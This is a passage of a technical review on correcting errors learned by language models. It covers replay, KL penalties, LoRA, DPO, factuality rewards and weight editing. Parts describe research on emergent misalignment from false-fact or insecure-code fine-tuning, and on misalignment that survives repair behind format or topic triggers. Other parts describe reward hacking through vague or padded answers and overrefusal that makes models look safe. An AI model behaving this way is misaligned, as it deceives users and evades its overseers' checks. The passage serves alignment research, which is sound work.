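A much stronger EWC penalty raised the figure for old facts to 86.9 percent, but the model then learned only 44.4 percent of the new ones. EWC was at some disadvantage because the researchers had no access to the pretraining data and had to estimate F from a sample of the familiar training questions.

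### Holding the outputs in place

The penalty in the last row compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of its earlier self:

L = L_new + λ · KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Penalizing it lets the weights change freely as long as the outputs stay similar. In models with seven and eight billion weights, the penalty kept accuracy on old facts at about 95 percent, compared with 85 to 86 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Applying it to only the 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary, but using 76 random tokens gave no protection. The benefit seems to come from preserving the ranking of plausible answers.

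That is a problem when the top-ranked answer is the error. Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty to the training questions themselves, which does little harm if the old model has no firm answer to them. With a learned error, the two parts of the loss pull in opposite directions. In the simplest form of the penalty, the combined loss is lowest when

p_new = (y + λ p_old) / (1 + λ)

where y is 1 for the true answer and 0 for every other. If the old model gave the false answer 0.90 and the true one 0.05, and λ is 1, training settles at 0.45 and 0.525. The margin is then only 0.15, however long the developer trains. For corrections, the penalty should therefore apply to text on other subjects.

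Replay supplies such text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a replay term to the loss:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

The second term can be the ordinary next-token loss on replayed text or the KL penalty computed on it. Developers outside the original company often can't get the pretraining data, so the researchers had models write their own replay text. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced medical abstracts, Python code and a passage on Cinderella. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With the KL penalty computed on text it had written itself, the model lost almost none of its accuracy on science and general-knowledge tests.

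The choice of loss mattered when the replay text came from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on this text made Llama forget more than it did with no replay. The researchers suggest that next-token training required Llama to learn an unfamiliar kind of text, while the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

Replay text that a model writes itself could also bring an error back, since a model that has learned a myth will sometimes repeat it. A developer could remove documents on the subject before using the rest. But replay text that never mentions the subject won't correct the error, as Tian and Rizoiu found with capitals.

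Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues pretrained very small models on English and then trained them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. Replay can also be insufficient when later training is aggressive. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained on repeated worked solutions lost 72.9 points after further training on answers alone, and replay reduced the loss only to 39.6 points.

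If a fraction ρ of the training steps goes to replay, learning the same new material takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or twice as many when ρ is one half. Replay may offset part of this increase. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports that replaying general web text also helped small models learn the target material, with a benefit equivalent to having up to 1.87 times as much of it. The benefit was largest for subjects that were rare in pretraining, so it may be smaller when correcting a common myth.

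### LoRA and the model's own outputs

LoRA may sound safe, but its added matrices still change the model's outputs. The evidence on forgetting is mixed:

- On BERT, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured forgetting of 0.6 percent with LoRA and 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning. The LoRA models also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5 percent against 64.5.
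- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the methods after they had learned about equally much. On medical questions, full fine-tuning learned 191 answers and forgot 264, while LoRA learned 193 and forgot 286.
- When *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) taught Qwen2.5 clinical guidelines, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Its largest losses, 11 and 14 points, were on a test of following instructions. Using general web text for half of the training helped full fine-tuning only slightly.

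LoRA's protection against forgetting probably comes in large part from learning less, so it may disappear if a developer keeps training until the model learns a difficult correction. LoRA can also be combined with the other remedies. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), adding a penalty weighted by each parameter's importance raised LoRA's accuracy on the original material from 60.9 to 65.9 percent.

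Another approach is to train the model on text it has just generated. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, causes much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because it uses the model's own outputs. But reinforcement learning can correct an error only if the model sometimes produces the true answer, which a model with an entrenched error may almost never do.

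In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put a demonstration of the right answer in the prompt of one copy of the model. They then trained a second copy, which did not see the demonstration, to match the first copy's predictions on text the second had written. This taught new skills and facts better than ordinary fine-tuning did, with less forgetting. To correct an error, a developer could put the corrected fact in the first copy's prompt. The second copy needs to keep writing new text during training. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), training on a fixed set of the prompted copy's answers led to more forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) adds that training a model on its own outputs does not always prevent forgetting, because how the method turns those outputs into weight updates also matters.

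Freezing part of the model could protect a correction during later training. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in a text. Their smallest model learned the format of the new task but only 1 percent of the new facts. Attention-only training therefore can't be used to make a correction, but it could suit later fine-tuning on, say, customer service chats. During training on 15,000 ordinary instructions, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with full training and 0.9 points with attention-only training. In the two larger models, the researchers had to restrict training to a single part of the attention layers to get this protection.

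### How unfamiliar facts produce false answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed that fine-tuning a model on true facts can make it less truthful. They first sorted questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could answer them. They put each question in ten different prompts and, for each prompt, took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct, and weakly known if only random samples were ever correct.

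They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training after five to ten passes, when accuracy on other questions was highest, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had dropped. A simple formula explained 86 percent of the variation:

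accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. The formula predicts 44.2 percent accuracy after the model learns a set of only known facts and 28.6 percent after it learns a set of only unknown ones. When every fact in the set was unknown, accuracy on facts the model had reliably known fell from 95.6 percent at the early stop to 55.8 percent after 50 passes.

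Most learned errors count as unknown or weakly known under this scheme, because the model rarely or never gives the true answer. Long training on weakly known facts also cut accuracy on reliably known facts to 73.5 percent. Gekhman and colleagues propose stopping early and leaving out unknown facts, but either remedy would prevent a correction, because the developer needs the model to learn exactly those examples. The developer therefore has to rely on replay or an output penalty to protect the rest of what the model has learned.

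One explanation for the harm is that such training teaches a model to guess. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, give the example of training a model to answer "1987" when asked for the birth year of John Estes, a man absent from its earlier training data. Because the model has no information about him to draw on, it learns to give a plausible year for any unfamiliar person. They propose teaching the facts first in one LoRA, then training a second LoRA to answer questions. They discard the first LoRA afterwards, but a developer making a correction would have to keep it. Consistent with this explanation, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's false answers tend to imitate the unfamiliar examples in its training data.

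The random place codes were as unfamiliar as the invented names but did little harm, which guessing does not easily explain. Interference between similar subjects fits the evidence better for facts a model already knew well. Guessing may still explain false answers about subjects the model knows little about, which the experiment with place codes did not measure.

A model can also apply a new fact in unrelated contexts. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that was taught that mammals appeared 79 million years ago and then used 79 for their running speed, the distance they travelled and even their DNA content. Facts that contradicted existing knowledge spread this way more than mundane ones did, which is a concern for corrections because they contradict what the model has learned. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute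 it* (2025) found that the probability a model assigns to a text's key words before training predicts how far they will spread. Either adding intermediate steps to the text or discarding part of each weight update reduced the spread by 50 to 95 percent, and the model still learned the fact.

### Text the model already believes

If unfamiliar truths do harm, familiar text might be better training material even when some of it is wrong. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with three models of about seven billion weights each, on biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. The training text was either from Wikipedia or written by the model itself. The researchers split each passage into single claims and kept either those that the Wikipedia article supported (an external filter) or those that a truth probe classified as true from the model's own activations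 (an internal filter). They matched the number of claims per passage, fine-tuned each model with LoRA, and measured the share of correct claims in its answers about new people, plots and terms.

| Training text | Mistral, biographies | Mistral, plots | Mistral, medical | Llama 2, plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% | 25.8% |
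| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 37.3% |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 59.1% |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% | 59.2% |

Fine-tuning on the model's own text with the internal filter gave the best result in all nine combinations of model and subject, though its lead was negligible for Llama 2 on plots. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowered accuracy in two of the nine.

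Much of the improvement over the original models came from the models saying less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to answer 29 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Even training on a random selection of claims from its own text raised its accuracy on biographies to 53.4 percent. The comparison between training sets is fairer because the researchers matched their length. But they trained for ten times as many steps on the Wikipedia text, and the results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest that long training on unfamiliar facts could have lowered the scores of the model trained on it.

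This method can make a model more careful, but it can't correct a learned error. If a model's activations represent the arthritis myth as true, the internal filter will keep the myth and discard the correction. The results are more useful for deciding what to mix with corrective data. Text the model already represents as true may be safer to add than unfamiliar facts, even accurate ones.

### Training against a belief

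Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, whose work on single false facts was discussed earlier, began with a broader experiment. They took questions on arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sport, had the model write wrong answers, and then asked it three times to make each answer worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer is Madrid, while a top-level answer is that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers were harmful.

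They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level with LoRA and asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. The share of misaligned answers was 4 percent after training on the mildest wrong arithmetic and more than 60 percent after training on the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with the model's initial disbelief in the answers it was trained on, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another. The pattern also appeared in a smaller Qwen model and in Google's Gemma-4-31B. General ability remained mostly intact, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

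The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely but still favoured the true answer in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. But in this experiment, the models believed the answers less as the answers became more absurd, so the absurdity might have caused the misalignment whatever the models believed.

The experiments with single facts separate the two somewhat better. Each false claim reversed one fact that the model firmly held, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. The researchers measured the strength of the surviving true belief as the gap between a truth probe's scores for the true and false statements. Misalignment rose with this gap, although it was higher for the claim about Pluto than the gap predicted.

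Belief can't fully explain the rise in misalignment, because at the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly when the training answers came from a coherent story than when they came from an order to deceive by asserting the claim. The researchers removed both prompts before training, but that order may have left traces in the wording of the answers. A simple word-count classifier distinguished the two kinds of answer with 89 percent accuracy, though it did little better than chance on a fact it had not seen.

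The two experiments are also less consistent with each other than the summary suggests. With single facts, misalignment was highest where the truth probe still favoured the truth. With the graded wrong answers, the probe became worse at separating true from false as misalignment rose, and only the multiple-choice answers showed that the old belief had survived. The study therefore relies on different measurements of "belief" in the two experiments.

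Checking the training data would not have warned of the harm. Two content filters flagged at most about 2 percent of the answers in any false-fact dataset, but more than 75 percent of those in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. A method that looks for traits such as dishonesty in the model's activations could distinguish false data from true data, but it could not predict which version would do more harm.

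### Would a true correction do the same?

A true correction could cause the same conflict, because a model cannot distinguish a truth that contradicts what it has learned from a falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test this. Their true datasets repeated what the model had already learned, and models trained on them gave misaligned answers at the normal rate. They also excluded facts about events after the model's training data ended, because the model had learned nothing about those events that the facts could contradict. Any claim that real updates have the same effect as planted falsehoods is therefore an inference.

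True corrections should do less harm than false ones. Most learned errors are plausible, so the truth will seldom conflict with the model's other knowledge as sharply as a floating Eiffel Tower would. The truth is also more likely to agree with the model's training data or stored knowledge, so less of the old belief should survive.

The risk looks greatest when a developer corrects an entrenched error with short, repeated assertions. The model may then learn to state the truth while still representing the false claim as true, much like the models instructed to deceive. Varied documents that explain why the truth holds resemble the coherent story and should be safer, but the experiments used only question-and-answer training with LoRA, not SDF.

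A direct test would take myths that a model rates as highly probable and train one copy of the model on the truth. It would train a second copy on falsehoods that the model had rated just as improbable as those truths. If both copies became equally misaligned, the cause would be the conflict with what the model had already learned, whether or not the new claims were true. If only the second did, true corrections would be much safer than experiments with planted falsehoods suggest. Until someone runs that test, developers can ask a model the same unrelated questions before and after each correction. They should also ask a control model trained on familiar truths, because even truthful training can lower benchmark scores.

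## Correcting patterns of error with worked examples and graded answers

Many learned errors are habits, such as multiplying out brackets wrongly, agreeing with mistaken users, or answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty. A habit can affect any number of prompts, so a developer can't correct it by supplying one missing answer. Corrective data has to show where the right pattern applies and where it doesn't. For example, a model should keep its answer when a user wrongly disputes it but change it when the user is right. Training only on the first case could teach the model to contradict users even when they are right.

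### How a wrong method takes hold

The algebra experiments by Liu and colleagues show how easily a mistake taught to a model spreads. Their software generates linear equations of 16 types, with step-by-step solutions that are either correct or contain a mistake known from studies of students. They first trained each model on 2,000 correct solutions per type, until it solved at least 90 percent of the problems. Then they trained it on between 100 and 3,200 solutions that all contained the same mistake.

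Many mistakes took far fewer examples to learn than the correct methods had. One such mistake turns A(Bx + C) into Bx + AC. With 400 examples, a model made this mistake on 90 percent of the problems where it could occur.

Mixing in 200 to 400 correct solutions restored most of the accuracy that the models lost on types of problem where the mistake could not occur. But the models still made the mistake on 90 to 95 percent of the problems where it could occur. To remove it, a developer would presumably need correct solutions to the problems that the model gets wrong. The researchers mixed the correct and wrong examples in the same training run, so they showed how to limit the mistake's effect on other problems but did not test whether further training could correct it afterwards.

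Teaching the models ten mistakes at once did less harm than teaching them one. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models learned the mistakes, but their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93 to 98 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model tell right reasoning from wrong. If so, a developer could correct related procedures together.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

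Similar boundaries matter when a model accepts a false statement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten bad habits in small open models. One of these models, Google's Gemma-2-2B, could state a fact correctly when asked neutrally and then contradict it under pressure. For example, it might name Canberra as Australia's capital but accept Sydney when asked to continue a document that named Sydney.

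The agents' best method for this habit used pairs of prompts that asked the model to continue truthfully from a given statement. The prompts in each pair were identical except that the statement was true in one and false in the other. The training answer began with a short correction if the statement was false and otherwise continued directly from it.

Pairing false statements with true ones keeps the model from learning to object to everything. Suppose a model objects to every statement with a probability of 0.95. Its loss on the choice between objecting and continuing is about 0.05 for the false statements and 3.0 for the true ones, an average of 1.5. If it instead objects to the false statements and continues after the true ones, each with a probability of 0.95, the average falls to 0.05. Without the true statements, both models would have the same loss, so training would not favor either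 one.

The model could also have learned the shortcut of ignoring anything added to a question, so the training set included ordinary formatting instructions for it to obey. The set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples, with answers based on what the model itself said under neutral conditions. On the tests where the agents were trying to raise the model's score, the method closed 82 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

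The gain was smaller in open-ended conversations where another AI model tried to draw out deception. On a scale where 10 is worst, the best method for reducing deception scored 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model.

### Grading one answer above another

Worked examples show a model what to write. Graded answers also show it what to avoid. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The loss is

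L = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here π gives the probabilities of the model in training and π_ref those of a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. If the preferred answer is true and the rejected one false, the formula reduces to

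L = −log σ(β(m − m_ref))

where m is the margin between the true and false answers and m_ref is its value before training. With β = 0.1, a model that favours Sydney over Canberra might change in either of these ways:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Anything else | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.9 | 0.69 |
| The truth replaces the error | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
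| Both answers fade | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.981 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

DPO scores the last two outcomes equally, although in the last one the model has almost stopped giving the right answer. Adding the ordinary next-token loss on the true answer separates them, because that loss is 0.69 in the second row and 4.6 in the third.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to reduce errors that models had picked up or made up. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write several short biographies of each person and several answers to each medical question. GPT-3.5 split every answer into single claims. The researchers graded the answers either by the share of claims that Wikipedia supported or by how consistently a model repeated each claim when asked about it 20 times. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, the higher-graded one became the preferred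 answer.

With 296 people and ten biographies each, this gives up to 13,320 pairs without any human labelling. The medical set, with 900 questions and six answers each, gives up to 13,500. The researchers tested the models on people and medical conditions that were not in the training set:

| Llama 2 | Biographies: correct claims | Wrong claims | Medical answers: correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
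| Before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, graded by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, graded by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Human checkers confirmed large gains for the earlier Llama 1 model trained with Wikipedia grading. The test subjects weren't in the training pairs, so the models can't have learned the missing facts about them there. They probably learned a general habit of making claims they were more likely to get right.

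Grading by consistency works poorly for learned errors. If a model says in all 20 samples that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the myth gets a perfect grade, and DPO may strengthen it. For such errors, the grades have to come from an outside source.

### Lowering the falsehood to make room for the truth

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, used DPO to target specific falsehoods. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If "brand A's shoes are red" appears in the training text a thousand times more often than "brand B's shoes are blue", a model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red", whatever the brand. Their method lowers the probability of such popular wrong answers while training the model on the right ones.

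To find the wrong answers, they had the model list its most probable completions for each type of question and counted which ones came up most often. Each training example paired the truth with a falsehood from the 20 most frequent. The loss added next-token training to DPO:

L = L_DPO + λL_next-token

They applied it to models that had finished pretraining, so despite its name the method is a form of continued pretraining. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, the combination worked much better than either part alone:

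| Model | Original accuracy | DPO alone | Next-token training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

DPO alone made all three models less accurate, much as suggested by the example in which both answers became less likely. In Qwen3-4B, the share of questions with the right answer anywhere among the 50 most probable completions fell from 31.6 to 18.1 percent. On a second test based on Wikidata, however, DPO alone raised accuracy, so whether it fails depends on the data.

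The training examples came from PopQA itself, with about 13,000 questions repeated to make 38,000 samples. These scores therefore mainly measure how well the models learned the facts they were taught. They don't show a general improvement in truthfulness like the one Tian and colleagues found when they tested models on people not covered in training.

The researchers intervened before chat training because they expected finished chatbots to resist new knowledge. Their results support this only weakly, since accuracy on PopQA rose by 24.6 percentage points in the base version of Qwen3-4B and by 22.5 in the chat version. They report no noticeable decline in other abilities, but the 4B model lost 5.7 points on a test of difficult reasoning and 2.7 on school mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score far more, from 83.6 percent to almost zero.

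### Rewarding factual answers

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs. Online reinforcement learning instead has the model write new answers throughout training, scores each one and makes the better ones more likely. With several answers to the same prompt, a common method subtracts their average reward from each:

advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward for the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every answer contains the same myth and earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a model gives the true answer 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of groups of eight answers will include it. For an entrenched error, a developer may need to train on worked examples first, so that the model produces some correct answers to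 reward.

The reward also has to be hard to exploit. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were correct learned to write short, vague answers. Rewarding detail as well opened another loophole. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model described him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers settled on a reward with three parts:

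R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those that a checking program finds correct using web searches. B is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from before training, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one answer makes nine claims, all correct, and another makes 25, of which 20 are correct. If B is the same for both, the shorter answer scores higher when λ is 0.1, and the longer one scores higher when λ is 0.2. A developer who cares more about avoiding falsehoods than about detail should therefore keep λ small.

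Training used about 7,000 machine-written prompts, including 3,000 for preparatory fine-tuning. Across six tests, the share of false or unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the answers contained 23 percent more correct claims. The training reward and the final tests used versions of the same checking program, so the measured gains may be overstated. A checker that relies on web searches could also mark a myth as correct if many websites repeat it.

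A reward for the final answer doesn't show which step of the reasoning went wrong, and the models in the algebra experiments had to be shown the steps. *KnowRL* (2025) therefore applies a factuality reward to the model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits the reasoning into sentences and has a language model check each one against evidence. Both keep a separate reward for a correct answer.

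### Reversing a broad fault with a little good data

Some bad behaviors seem to disappear after very little corrective training. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, resembles one that can follow from training a model on statements it would otherwise treat as false. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code and then tried to reverse it.

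The researchers fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1 percent of its answers to a set of 44 test prompts were misaligned. They report using 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, but either figure is a small fraction of the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, with 0.5 percent of answers still misaligned.

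Training on good but unrelated examples, in this case health advice, suppressed the wider misbehaviour but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still more common than normal after 180 steps.

Wang and colleagues attribute the speed of these changes to personas, the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If bad training mostly activates an existing persona, a few good examples may be enough to restore the usual one. Correcting a false fact involves no such change of persona, so it may take much more data.

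Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that a repair of this kind can leave the fault in place for prompts resembling the data that caused it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. With all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score was close to the original model's. But when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

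That failure is still rare. Mixing good and bad data in a single training run hid a much higher rate of misalignment. When 20 percent of the examples were insecure code and the rest ordinary conversation, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but with the Python prompt, 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned. The experiments were not designed to compare the two approaches, but they suggest that good data works better when it comes after the bad data than when it is mixed in.

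The trigger can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained model always answered "I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

Training on conversations about everyday subjects may hardly change how a model responds to requests that look like code, because the two kinds of prompt are very different. A developer should therefore include corrective examples with the same format and subject as the bad data, and test the repair on similar prompts. This is easy when the bad data came from a known fine-tuning set, but much harder when the model learned the error from scattered web pages.

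### Stories about good behaviour

Another possibility is to teach a habit through documents that describe it, as SDF does with facts. Researchers call this alignment midtraining when the documents show AI systems behaving well and the training comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of this method on a model about the size of o4-mini.

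The company trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI system faces a choice and acts well. The documents included news reports, textbook chapters and film plots. It trained a second copy on the same amount of text about systems that act badly, and left this stage out for a third. It then trained all three in the same way on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

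On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the first two behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. Later reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

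The training text contained more than eight times the 40 million tokens used to correct one fact in the earlier example, so a shortage of data seems an unlikely explanation, though OpenAI does not rule it out. Perhaps a story about an AI system that refuses to deceive mainly teaches a model what happens in such stories. Examples in which the model itself responds to a user train the behaviour more directly. OpenAI tried only one collection of documents, and other kinds, such as explanations of the rules a model should follow, might work better.

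### Automated search across ten habits

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, whose study produced the paired true and false statements, made the widest comparison of training methods. They covered ten habits, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination and concealing uncertainty. The models had 2 to 7 billion weights and had acquired these habits in their normal training. For each habit, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. Each method could train for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

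Progress on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. The mean is zero if any test shows no improvement. The top method for each of the ten habits also beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on a single test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap. It closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one related test and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on another.

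The training sets were small. The median ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, and for most habits the better methods did not use more data. The choice of loss mattered more in a follow-up on sycophancy, where the researchers restricted what the agents could use:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Next-token training on public data | 6.0% |
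| Next-token training on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term based on a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

This comparison used one small model, with one run per row. The best method for deception used only next-token training, so a more complex loss is not always necessary.

The methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten habits, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected methods that caused a statistically clear loss of ability, but this test had only 200 questions, so a drop of 11 points could pass this check. A model could also easily look safe by refusing too many requests. When agents tried to improve scores on only one test of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless ones. As a group, the rejected methods closed 80.1 percent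 of the gap on that test, compared with 28.6 percent for the accepted ones.

The researchers compared the agents' work on seven of the habits with ideas from 28 people experienced in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven. The people had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents chose the best of roughly 150 attempts.

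In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only part of its usual alignment training. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an audit of all ten habits to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Sonnet had used that same audit to choose between its attempts, so the score probably overstates how well the repair would carry over to other situations. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

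## Editing the weights directly

The methods described so far all train a model on text. Model editing instead calculates a change to a few weight matrices and adds it to the model. The best-known editing methods succeed almost every time on the tests their developers usually run. They do much worse when the edited model has to answer in its own words, and most of them eventually ruin the model with repeated use.

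### A layer that maps keys to values

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention comes first, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The last step of the feed-forward network multiplies a list of numbers k by a matrix W:

v = Wk

The layer adds the result v to the model's running representation of that position. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a memory. The key k identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value v carries facts about it, such as its location in Seattle. If this is right, a developer can correct a fact by changing the value that W returns for one key.

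To choose a layer, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers record its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representation of the subject's name, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore the recorded activity at one position in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activity carried information the model needed.

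Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, could complete correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring one middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name raised it by 8.7 percentage points. At the same token, restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for restoring attention outputs. The researchers concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

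### ROME's formula

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) uses a key k* for the subject and a value v* for the new fact. To find the key, it places the subject's name after short random texts and averages the keys that the layer computes. To find the value, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the layer's output. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still identifies the Space Needle as a tower.

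ROME then looks for the change Δ to W that produces the new value and disturbs other keys as little as possible. Let the columns of K be keys collected from ordinary text, and let r = v* − Wk* be the gap between the desired value and the current one. The disturbance is

‖ΔK‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = KKᵀ

and ROME minimises it under the condition Δk* = r. C records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction, so changes in busy directions cost more. The Lagrangian is

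½ tr(ΔCΔᵀ) − Λᵀ(Δk* − r)

Setting its derivative to zero gives ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore Δ = Λk*ᵀC⁻¹. The condition Δk* = r then fixes Λ, which gives

Δ = r k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This is a column multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

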